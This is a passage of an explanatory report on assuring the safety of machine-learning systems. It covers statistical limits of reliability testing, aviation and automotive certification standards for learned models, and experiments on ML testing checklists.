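| At most 77 injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 100 cars, about two months |
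| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 100 cars, 12.5 years |
| At most one failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | One copy, about 340,000 years |

The rates for cars are those of American drivers in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated the 275 million miles from an equivalent formula. They assumed the cars drive day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. If one death occurred during the test, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years.

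Driverless Future, a website on self-driving cars, objects that such calculations should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, because one crash can kill several people. Its figures raise the requirement by about 9%, which does not change the conclusion. Injuries, however, are common enough for a test fleet to measure.

The last row of the table comes from aviation, where designers have required failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour for the most critical functions. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used a stricter example, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that Littlewood and Strigini recognised the same limit on testing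 in 1993. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood called the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

These limits apply to all software, so by themselves they are no reason to treat machine learning differently. But makers of conventional flight software can supplement testing by showing that they wrote, reviewed and checked each piece of code against a requirement. Developers of learned models have less evidence of that kind, so they must rely more on tests that cannot establish very low failure rates.

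In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a contributor who co-wrote a follow-up to Kalra and Paddock's work prefers to ask how much a driving record adds to the confidence developers already had. Developers start with some confidence because nobody would build such a car without taking many precautions. For a learned model, though, sceptics and supporters disagree about how much confidence developers should start with.

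Faster testing helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, could meet their target after 1.3 years instead of more than a million. An X-ray model can also process images much faster than patients arrive. But someone has to know the right answer to every test case, and no hospital has three billion X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. The cases must also represent actual use, and testing on three billion images from fixed scanners would not show how reliable the model is on images from portable ones.

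### What retraining does to the record

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the system does not change during the *n* trials. Butler and Finelli treat each repair as producing a new program, whose record starts at zero. Suppose the developers of Kalra and Paddock's 100 cars retrain the driving model every three months, so that each version drives about 5.5 million miles. If earlier miles don't count, driving that far without a death shows only that the current version causes at most about 55 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 50 times the human rate. The developers could claim no more than this even after 12.5 years and 275 million miles without a death.

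Ignoring all the earlier miles is too strict if successive versions are similar. Engineers can try to extrapolate between versions with a reliability growth model, which estimates how much safer a program becomes as they remove faults. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth. The trend implied that reaching the target would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take more than 300,000 years. The method also assumes that repairs steadily improve the program, and entanglement makes this less certain.

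Developers can also replay recorded drives through the new version. This recovers some of the lost evidence, but if the new version brakes earlier than the old one, the recording cannot show how the driver behind would have reacted. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* concedes that the assumption of an unchanging system is normally wrong. It argues that the calculation is still useful because a safety claim that fails even under this favourable assumption is certainly too optimistic.

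Aviation regulators have so far considered only models that do not change in service, which avoids the worst of the problem. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, even moving an approved model to different computing hardware requires developers to work out which evidence they must collect again.

### Why some practices may still transfer

People can often recognise a failure without being able to define success. A radiologist can report that a model missed a fracture even if nobody has specified what all fractures look like. Wei and Heim argue that general-purpose AI makes reporting more important, because a model may show new abilities after release and cause kinds of harm that auditors did not look for. But reporting depends on somebody noticing the failure. A pilot who narrowly misses a mountain knows that something went wrong, while a patient who gets plausible but mistaken advice from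 a chatbot may never find out that it was mistaken.

A second argument comes from safety engineering. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as failures to control a system, not just as failures of its parts. A reader of the 2026 post described how this approach can work without the missing specification. Engineers list the outcomes they want to prevent, identify the states in which outside events could cause them, and design the system to stay out of those states. For model B, the unwanted outcome is treatment based on a misread portable image, and the dangerous state is one in which such an image reaches a doctor with only the model's reading. The hospital can prevent that state with a rule that sends all portable images to a radiologist, without anyone needing to know what is happening inside the model.

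Designers can also use conventional software to enforce limits on a learned component. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designing critical systems so that only a few interacting parts enter the reliability calculation. Suppose a model recommends insulin doses and a simple program blocks any dose above a safe maximum. If the model recommends a dangerous overdose at most once in 1,000 times, and the blocking program fails at most once in a million, both will fail together at most once in a billion times. By the 3/*n* rule, the team can support these figures with 3,000 tests of the model and 3 million of the blocking program, instead of 3 billion of the whole system.

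The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. Butler and Finelli warn that experiments cannot confirm independence at very low failure rates. A wrong patient weight in the hospital's records, for example, could make both programs fail at once. Limits also have to be simple enough to write down, so the blocking program stops a huge dose but allows one that is within the limit and still wrong for the patient. A chatbot that gives medical advice has no single number to cap.

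### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents will happen in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, however well people run them. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to step in. A nuclear power plant has both properties. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled. Perrow also argued that adding safety devices can backfire because each one makes the system more complex.

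Another group of researchers studied organisations that seemed likely to have disasters but had not, including an aircraft carrier, an air traffic control system and a nuclear power plant. The book *Organizing for Reliability* argues that their record came from a culture in which everyone pays attention to how events are unfolding and what they might be missing, not just from control procedures, redundancy or technology. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe described such organisations as preoccupied with failure, reluctant to simplify, attentive to daily operations, committed to resilience, and willing to let the person who knows most make the decision. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* argues that in high-risk uses, people and AI must together function as an organisation of this kind.

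Perrow's theory predicts that machine-learning accidents will depend mainly on how a system is connected to the world. Entanglement adds complexity, and so do undeclared consumers, Sculley and colleagues' term for programs that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. Coupling is looser when a radiologist reviews readings the next morning, with time to catch an error, than when an agent can delete files before anyone looks. If Perrow is right, the remedy is to add delays and reversible steps, or not to build the system. High-reliability theory predicts instead that companies using similar models will have very different accident records, and that those whose staff report problems readily will do better.

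Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory are both hard to refute. A follower of Perrow can say that a safe system has not had its accident yet, and a defender of high-reliability theory can say that an organisation that had an accident was never highly reliable. High-reliability research also began by selecting organisations that had succeeded. Without a comparison group of organisations that had disasters, it cannot show that those organisations lacked the same habits.

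The organisations it studied also used established technology, while AI companies are developing new technology. A reader of *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* (2023), a post on safety culture in AI companies, thought that makers of computer chips and driverless cars were a better model. These companies have separate verification teams whose job is to find as many important faults as they can. The post cites a group of five Iowa hospitals that took eight years to reduce its rate of serious safety events, which is a long time for a company that replaces its main product several times a year. The post's author was unsure what the rate measured.

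Wei and Heim use Perrow's theory to argue for incident reporting. They reason that if some accidents are inevitable, people need a way to learn from them. This is sensible, since accidents can become less frequent even if some will always happen.

### When a practice becomes a ritual

Critics also warn that a badly fitting practice can do more harm than having none. If a company adopts a checklist with questions that nobody can answer clearly, staff may tick the boxes just to get on with their work. When nothing bad happens, they learn that they can tick a box without checking anything, and start to treat the important items the same way. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called this gradual acceptance of broken rules the normalisation of deviance. Before the disaster, the shuttle had flown successfully several times despite erosion of its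 O-ring seals. According to the U.S. Army's *When Cutting Corners Becomes the Norm*, that history helped managers to overrule engineers worried about launching in the cold.

Software teams do something similar when they rerun an intermittently failing test until it passes, an example from Luu's *Normalization of deviance*. Machine learning makes this especially easy because a team can retrain a model from a different random starting point and test it again. If an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 64%. In a post relayed by Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, a security writer argues that vendors are similarly growing used to trusting the output of language models, although the models do not follow instructions consistently.

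A reader of the 2023 post reported that staff at a high-security laboratory handling the COVID virus put off replacing filters and batteries when their protective suits signalled that replacement was due, despite a month of training and an exam. This second-hand account supports the warning about drift, but not the claim that poor fit causes it, because replacing filters is a suitable rule for a virus laboratory.

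Checklist items that fit poorly probably make drift worse, and the remedy is to remove them. The 2023 post suggests separating the rules that definitely matter from those that exist to protect the organisation from blame. The contrast between South Carolina's adapted surgical checklists and Ontario's province-wide order also supports this. Non-punitive reporting is less prone to drift than a long checklist, because staff file a report only when they have something to say. It can still become a ritual if managers set a quota for reports or never act on them.

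### Predictions to check

| Evidence | If the sceptics are right | If the practices transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Failures after retraining | Old failures return, or new ones replace them | Repairs last, and repeated tests catch side effects |
| Checklists | Teams tick boxes and miss the same problems as before | Teams catch more known mistakes, such as overlapping data |
| Incident reports | Reports pile up without identifying anything to change | Reports lead to new limits on use, even when the cause inside the model is unknown |
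| Staged deployment | Good results at one stage say little about the next | Early stages reveal most of the serious failures |
| Companies with similar models | Accident rates depend on the system's complexity and coupling | Accident rates depend on how well staff report and respond |

Failure rates across successive versions of one system would be the most informative of these, provided that the operator records how much each version is used and the conditions of use stay similar. If the rate jumps after each update, the sceptics are right about the most important point, that experience with one version is a poor guide to the next. A steady fall would show that developers can carry lessons from one version to another, but not whether reports, checklists or better models caused it.

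## Safety standards graded by consequence, and their revision for machine learning

Manufacturers want to put learned models into aircraft and cars, so the committees that write safety standards for those industries have had to decide which requirements a model can meet. The main standards grade their requirements by the consequences of failure.

### Levels for aircraft and car software

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, dates from 2011 and keeps the approach of the 1992 version. Engineers first assess what would happen to a flight if a function failed or gave a wrong output, and that assessment determines the software's level.

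| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor, such as a slight increase in workload | 26 | No set amount |
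| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No set amount |

An objective is something the developers must show, for example that the code matches its requirements. At level A, someone other than the developer must confirm 30 of the 71 objectives, while at level C only five need this confirmation.

Suppose a manufacturer wants an alert that sounds when an aircraft is about to land on a taxiway by mistake. If the alert fails, the crew can still look out of the window and the controller may notice, so the engineers class the failure as major and assign level C. They require the alert to warn the crew when the aircraft is below 500 feet and not lined up with a runway. The finished program compares the aircraft's satellite position with a stored map, and its central line triggers the warning if two conditions are both true, that the aircraft is low and that it is not lined up.

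The engineers then link each requirement forward to code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that code with no matching requirement counts against the manufacturer even if it works correctly. The tests also have to exercise the code. One test at 300 feet over a taxiway runs every statement, which is enough for level C. Level B would need a second test in which the alert stays silent, say at 300 feet in line with a runway. Level A would need a third, at 2,000 feet over a taxiway, to show that height alone can change the outcome.

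Carmakers use ISO 26262, first issued in 2011 and revised in 2018. Its levels run the other way, from A up to D, and depend on more than the consequence. Engineers add scores for how severe the injuries could be (up to 3), how often drivers are in the situation (up to 4) and how hard it would be for people to avoid the harm (up to 3). A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. An automatic brake that stops a car for no reason on a motorway might score 10. If the designers allow only a brief, gentle braking pulse that other drivers can easily handle, the third score could drop to 1, which would lower the total to 8 and the level to B.

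### Where a neural network breaks the chain

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the stored map with a camera and a neural network that recognises runways. The engineers can classify the failure as before, because the danger to the crew is the same. They can still write a requirement for the alert as a whole, but they cannot break "recognise a runway" down into a requirement for each of the network's parameters.

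The program that runs the network is still ordinary code, mostly multiplication and addition, and engineers can trace and test all of it. But the same code could run a network that recognises cats. This one recognises runways because of the values of its parameters, which came from training. A test on a single photograph could therefore meet level C's coverage requirement and give almost no evidence about whether the alert works.

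SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first major publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), is a 61-page statement of concerns that compares existing standards with the way developers build learned models. The committee's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), summarises the mismatch. The existing standards assume that engineers put their knowledge into written requirements, but a learned model's function comes from data. The standards also assume that people design software others can understand and audit, and that its code is traceable to what the aircraft needs. Nobody can directly understand the design of a complex learned model, and its details do not trace back to a need.

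The statement also raised problems that code inspection would not solve. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, these include gaps in training data, unexpected behaviour, and the difficulty of feeding uncertain outputs into conventional systems. The committee concluded that the old methods were not enough on their own and set out what a new standard would need.

### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its replacement learning assurance. EASA developed the idea in projects, the first in 2020, with Daedalean, a company working on neural networks for aircraft. According to Aviation Today (2021), the agency reasoned that checks should shift to the data and the learning process. The main difficulty would be guaranteeing that a model trained on samples performs well enough on data it has not seen.

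For the taxiway alert, the engineers would first declare an operating domain, the conditions in which the alert is meant to work. They might list certain airports, a range of approach angles, daylight and a minimum visibility. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of EASA's latest guidance, describes this domain as a proxy for traceability. Since engineers can't trace an output to a rule, they can instead check that it arose in conditions the manufacturer had declared and tested.

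Next they have to show that their data are correct and cover the domain, and that the training and test sets are separate. One suggested method is to divide the domain into small cells and check that each contains enough data. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) points out that the number of cells grows quickly as conditions are added. Five conditions, each split into ten bands, give 100,000 cells, and ten conditions give 10 billion. No manufacturer can photograph approaches in all of them, so engineers have to argue that some conditions don't interact or that some cells cannot occur.

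EASA also wants a numerical limit on how much worse the model could do on new data. The simplest limit comes from a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality. If *n* test images are independent and come from the same conditions as the images in use, then with 95% confidence:

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln 20 / 2*n*)

With 10,000 test images, the added term is about 1.2 percentage points, so a network that misreads 1% of them misreads at most about 2.2% of images in use. Halving the added term takes four times as many test images. The limit does not cover conditions that the test images leave out, which is why the declared domain matters so much.

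The trained network then has to run on the aircraft's computer, which may be less powerful than the machines used for training. Engineers must show that converting the network for that computer has not degraded its behaviour. Once the network is in service, the organisation must track its performance, look for deviations and keep records that investigators can use. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the model is not allowed to continue learning in operation. Developers must retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a documented change process. This prevents unnoticed changes in behaviour but delays repairs prompted by incident reports.

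### EASA's AI levels and the order of its guidance

EASA also grades systems by how much authority they have. These levels are separate from the criticality levels, so a system that only advises a pilot could still be highly critical if its advice were dangerous and hard to check.

| AI level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 0 | The system analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | The system helps a person to perceive something or choose an action |
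| 2 | The system acts automatically, and a person oversees it and can override it |
| 3 | The system acts with little or no human involvement at the time |

The taxiway alert belongs at Level 1. EASA covered that level first, in a concept paper in December 2021, and added Level 2 in a second issue in March 2024. EASA described the second issue as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. The first formal proposal for rules, NPA 2025-07, followed on 10 November 2025, according to EASA's (2026) paper for Asian and Pacific regulators. The proposal is partly a response to the EU's AI Act.

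NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2. It includes supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, and unsupervised learning, in which the algorithm finds patterns in examples without answers. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA left reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) and generative AI, such as chatbots, for later. Comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September, EASA had not published its responses or a second proposal, which would apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

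EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue also covers Level 3, reinforcement learning, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. Guidance is therefore well ahead of binding rules, and early applicants have to agree special conditions with the regulator for each project. The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, has consulted on one such condition, on the grounds that existing certification specifications do not adequately cover machine learning.

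Proposed Issue 03 would also change how the agency sets criticality levels. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that a system which makes operations safer overall could qualify for a one-level reduction. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures or take a system below a set minimum. There is some logic to this, since strict evidence requirements can keep a useful alert out of the cockpit. But the applicant would have to show the benefit before the system has much of a service record, so there could be little evidence to justify the reduction.

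The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to giving AI even limited authority in safety-critical work. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they make decisions. Read strictly, this would exclude almost all deep neural networks. EASA instead asks for explanations suited to the user. A pilot needs to know when to distrust an alert, while an investigator needs technical detail.

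### A joint standard that is running late

The joint SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing a standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, that both EASA and the FAA could accept. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), manufacturers should be able to show compliance with EASA's future rules by following it.

Its publication date has slipped repeatedly. In mid-2025 EUROCAE was aiming for the end of that year. By August the committee had received about 1,800 comments on an SAE ballot and was aiming for June 2026. The working group's page on EUROCAE's site, *Artificial Intelligence*, now gives the date as 31 December 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) lists the standard as still in draft as of 2 October. Engineers already refer to the draft. For example, *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*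 (2026) cites the version that went out for open consultation in 2025.

The draft keeps more of the old system than it replaces:

| Existing practice | Treatment of a learned model |
|---|---|
| Classify the failure and assign a level | Kept |
| Write requirements for the whole function | Kept, with required performance and an operating domain |
| Trace the design to requirements | For the model, replaced by records of the data and training behind each version |
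| Measure how much of the code the tests exercise | For the model, replaced by checks on data coverage and performance |
| Verify the software and hardware | Kept for the code and equipment that run the model |
| Reassess evidence after a change | Kept, with checks on data, training and conversion |

Committee members therefore accepted the sceptics' argument about tracing and coverage, but not the stronger claim that certification is impossible without a complete specification. They apply new requirements to the model and its data processing, and treat the two together as one part of a conventional aircraft system.

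The first edition of the standard covers only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, and only up to level C. It leaves human factors and information security to separate work. EUROCAE expects a study of reinforcement learning in June 2027, and the committee plans to cover more learning methods in a second edition. There is no agreed guidance for levels A and B, and EASA also intends to exclude them at first. The new standard therefore offers no route to approval for the most dangerous functions, where better reliability would matter most.

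### The FAA's incremental approach

The FAA has started with individual projects and expects broader standards to follow. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its 2024 roadmap as a strategy rather than detailed certification rules. Under the roadmap, manufacturers should use existing processes unless these are clearly inadequate, begin with low-criticality functions, and submit models that do not change in service.

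Collins Aerospace tried this with a small neural network that suggests the best cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computing. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function was rated level D. Collins described the network's operating domain, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on how to show compliance. The FAA did not relax the usual assurance requirements just because the network was one part of a larger program.

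The Collins project shows that regulators can approve a neural network under existing rules, but it is weak evidence that they could do so for more critical functions. Level D sets no minimum for code coverage, so Collins did not have to solve one of the main problems in the 2021 statement of concerns. The incremental approach also has not removed the need for a general standard. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI.

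### Cars and assurance cases

The neural network that processes a car's camera images can miss a pedestrian even when every part works and the code is correct. ISO 26262 mainly addresses faults, so it does not fully cover such failures. According to Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, engineers using ISO 26262 ask whether they have correctly implemented the specified function, while those using ISO 21448, whose full edition came out in 2022, ask whether the function is safe enough even when it works as specified. Engineers applying ISO 21448 to the missed pedestrian would look for conditions, such as glare or unusual clothing, that make the network fail, then improve the system or restrict its use.

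ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on the AI parts of road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full ISO standard. In a passage quoted by Critical Systems Labs, ISO/PAS 8800 acknowledges that it is "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low risk with AI. It instead calls for each project to make its own assurance case.

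An assurance case sets out a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS, a method for building assurance cases for machine learning. Engineers define the model's role in the system, set its safety requirements, and then justify the data, training, testing and deployment in turn.

For the taxiway alert, the top claim might be that it is acceptably safe at 20 named airports in daylight. A supporting claim might be that the network detects at least 99% of mistaken approaches, with 10,000 test approaches as evidence. The engineers would also have to argue that the test approaches are representative of real ones. A reviewer could object that none of the test approaches included a wet runway in low sun, and the manufacturer would then have to collect more data or narrow the claim.

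A safety case makes weak points easier to find than a list of completed tasks would. It also gives the manufacturer more freedom, since each project chooses its own claims and arguments. Two companies could present cases that look equally tidy but rest on very different standards of evidence, and a case can leave out a hazard that nobody on the project has thought of. The value of a safety case depends largely on whether the reviewer has the expertise and independence to reject a bad argument.

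### A possible route to the higher levels

Developers have used existing methods for some learned systems up to level C, including one that classifies runway signs. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that higher levels require more than these methods. They tested a way to meet the additional requirements for collision avoidance, where wrong advice could turn an aircraft towards another.

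The next generation of collision-avoidance systems chooses its advice from a table that engineers compute in advance. Even a heavily reduced version takes up over 2 gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can approximate the table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong. Christensen and colleagues compared the network's answer with every entry and, wherever the network was wrong, stored the correct entry in a small correction table, which the system consults first. In the best designs, the network got at least 97% of entries right. Together, the network and correction table were almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and over ten times smaller for vertical ones.

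At every table entry, the combined system gives the same advice as the original. The check covers only those entries, so engineers also have to deal with positions that fall between them. The experiment used simplified versions of the system, and the full tables are up to 10,000 times larger. More fundamentally, the method needs a complete table of right answers. Collision-avoidance engineers already have one, but nobody can write one for every possible photograph of a runway. The method may therefore let some networks into critical systems without helping those used because developers cannot specify the right answers.

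General-purpose language models are further from approval. Zietsman suggests applying aviation's requirements to the written instructions that govern a model, even though the model cannot meet them. Each instruction would need a way to check whether the model followed it, and the document would need conditions under which it expires. Zietsman reports that 37% of the AI governance documents in a companion study fell below a quality threshold set by Zietsman's own framework. This figure is not evidence that better documents lead to fewer failures.

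### Process evidence and failure rates

The FAA objects that the draft joint standard puts too much weight on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. A team can document its data perfectly and still produce a model that fails too often. Bezzecchi and colleagues list what the FAA wants to know about the deployed model, including its expected error, the confidence in that figure, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and its behaviour outside the operating domain.

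The objection also applies to conventional software, because meeting a DO-178C level, even level A, does not establish a failure rate. Regulators accept the standard partly because aircraft with software written to it have a long and good safety record. Learned models have no comparable record in aircraft, so the same kind of process evidence deserves less trust for them.

The standard's writers replied in their August 2025 presentation that they do take a performance-based approach, because "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". Requirements for the whole system determine how well the model must perform, and the ban on levels A and B limits the damage if the method proves inadequate. The writers also argued that a deployed model is software, which is either correct and qualified or neither.

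The first part of this reply is reasonable, because a team that follows the process but misses the performance threshold should fail. The last part is less convincing, because a network that misreads 1% of images is not simply correct or incorrect, and its failure rate in service depends on how often it is given the kinds of image it misreads.

The limit at level C is easier to defend. Aviation regulators generally want a major failure on an airliner to occur less than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a hazardous one less than about once in 10 million. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year could support the first figure after one year without such failures, but would need a century to support the second. The committee justifies the limit by the novelty of the technology. Another reason may be that, at level C, experience in service could reveal a mistaken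 approval fairly soon.

Even this is optimistic for the taxiway alert, which does nothing during most of a flight. Its failure rate per approach would be more informative than its rate per hour, and each retrained version would need new evidence. The monitoring EASA proposes could supply that evidence, provided operators count approaches as well as failures.

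## Experiments and before-and-after studies of checklists in machine learning

The committees that rewrote aviation's standards had to choose requirements for learned models without experiments showing which ones prevent failures. Researchers have run some experiments on checklists, but most are small and end before a system goes into use.

Machine-learning researchers use the word "checklist" for lists that do quite different jobs:

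| List | Typical item | Who answers | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering readiness | Can the team quickly go back to the previous version of the model? | The team that runs the system | How many of the tests teams carry out |
| Behavioural tests | Does the answer stay the same when a name in the text changes? | Whoever tests the model | Bugs found |
| Research reporting | Does the paper explain how the authors chose the training settings? | Authors of a paper | Share of papers that include the information |

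An engineering checklist is the most like a pilot's, because the team confirms steps it already knows are necessary. A list of behavioural tests prompts people to look for faults nobody has found yet. Reporting checklists are meant to let other people check the work.

### Google's ML Test Score

*The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) lists 28 tests for machine-learning systems in regular use, based on Google's experience with many such systems. There are seven tests each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting it, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals.

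Suppose a hospital scores its system for reading chest X-rays:

| Section | Example of a test | Automatic | By hand | Points (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Inputs have the expected format and range | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Model development | Accuracy is acceptable for each important group of cases | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Infrastructure | The team can restore the previous version | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Monitoring | Staff get a warning when incoming data change | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

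The hospital has 14.5 of 28 points, but its final score is 0.5, the score of its lowest section. Breck and colleagues would treat that as a sign of possible serious gaps. They use the lowest section because strength in one area cannot make up for neglect in another. If the hospital buys a portable scanner, its tests on images from fixed scanners will still pass. Nobody is monitoring the incoming images, so the model could misread those from the portable scanner for months.

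The rule also encourages teams to work on the area they have neglected. Automating all the data tests would add two points to the hospital's sum but leave its score at 0.5, while automating two of the missing monitoring tests would add the same two points and raise the score to 2.5. The extra credit for automation makes sense because a team has to repeat its tests every time it retrains a model.

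However, the score depends on whether a team runs a test, not how good the test is. The hospital could earn a full point for measuring accuracy by patients' age without measuring it by scanner. Breck and colleagues also scored teams they interviewed, but those scores only describe how much testing the teams do. To learn whether the list makes systems more reliable, someone would have to compare failure rates before and after teams adopt it, or between teams that use it and teams that don't.

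### The CheckList method

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presents CheckList, a method for testing models that process language. The tester fills in a grid. Each row is a capability, such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events, and each column is a type of test. The examples below come from a test of Google's commercial model for sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral.

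| Type of test | What the tester does | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple cases with a known answer | "I didn't love the food" should be negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Makes a change that should not affect the answer | Replace one place name with another in a tweet | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should push the answer one way, or at least not the other | Add "You are lame" to a tweet, which should not make it more positive | 34.6% |

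Invariance and directional tests do not require the right answer for the original text, so a tester can use thousands of real tweets without labelling them. But a model that called every tweet positive would pass every invariance test, so these tests can only supplement tests with known answers.

The method also exposed faults that a benchmark had not revealed. BERT, a research model, was wrong on 8.5% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation, but on 84.8% of simple sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't".

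### Did the list or the software find the bugs?

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried CheckList with the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model. In about five hours the team thought of roughly 30 tests, and the researchers helped implement about 20 of them. The team found many new bugs, even though it already tested the model extensively and customers had been reporting faults for years. The trial had no comparison group, so five hours of careful testing without CheckList might also have found new bugs.

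In a second study, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a version of BERT that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six people worked unaided as a control group. Another six received a list with short descriptions of capabilities to test, and the last six received the list and software that turns one template into many test cases.

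| Average per person | Unaided | List only | List and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases in each test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

People given both the list and the software wrote more than twice as many tests as the unaided group and found almost three times as many bugs. Most of the gain seems to have come from the list, which accounted for 3.3 of the 4 additional bugs. The 0.7 added by the software is too small to trust with six people in each group. People with only the list also found more bugs per test than the unaided group (0.54 compared with 0.38), so writing more tests does not fully explain the extra bugs they found. The list led them to test capabilities they would otherwise have overlooked.

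The software may still help find faults that appear only in some cases. A model might handle negation with "didn't" but not with "can't say I", and a test with five examples could easily miss the difference. Ribeiro and colleagues noticed that people without the software often tested the right idea with too little variety to expose the fault.

The participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but someone who had written no tests later rated them again and reached nearly identical totals. The small size of the groups is a more serious weakness, since one or two unusually skilled testers could have changed a group's average. The study also didn't test whether developers could remove the bugs by retraining without causing new ones.

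These models date from 2019 or earlier, and their failure rates can't be used to estimate those of current language models. Testing a chatbot this way is also harder, because it can give the same correct answer in many ways. A sentiment model assigns one of three labels, so a tester can see at once whether its answer has changed.

Researchers still use the idea. In *ReviewerGPT*, Liu and Shah (2023) asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two research abstracts and found that bombastic language could make it choose the worse one. Rabanser and colleagues' robustness scores for recent agents are based on the same idea. But these studies measure how well models perform, not how much a list helps the people testing them. No one seems to have repeated the 18-person experiment with a current model. In a repeat, the template software would probably matter less than it did in 2020, because a tester can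 now ask a language model to write 200 cases.

### Reporting checklists at research conferences

In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began requiring authors to complete a checklist when they submitted a paper. The checklist covered topics such as data, code, training settings and error bars. The conference also adopted a code-sharing policy. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) compared the results with those of other conferences.

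| Conference | Policy on code | With code at submission | Accepted papers with code in final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Allowed | Not given | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Encouraged, and considered in decisions | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected but not required | 40% | 74.4% |

The checklist probably explains only a small part of this increase. ICML reached 67% a year before it adopted a version of the checklist. Researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2018 had already filled in a trial version when they submitted their final papers, and fewer than half shared code. The new policy and a general trend towards sharing are more likely causes.

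Some of the authors' answers were also doubtful. Reviewers confirmed that code was included in only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had included it, although some reviewers may have missed it. Authors marked error bars as not applicable in 36% of submissions, but only 9% of submissions were mainly about theory. Among reviewers, 34% said the checklist answers helped them evaluate a paper. Pineau and colleagues acknowledge having no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers.

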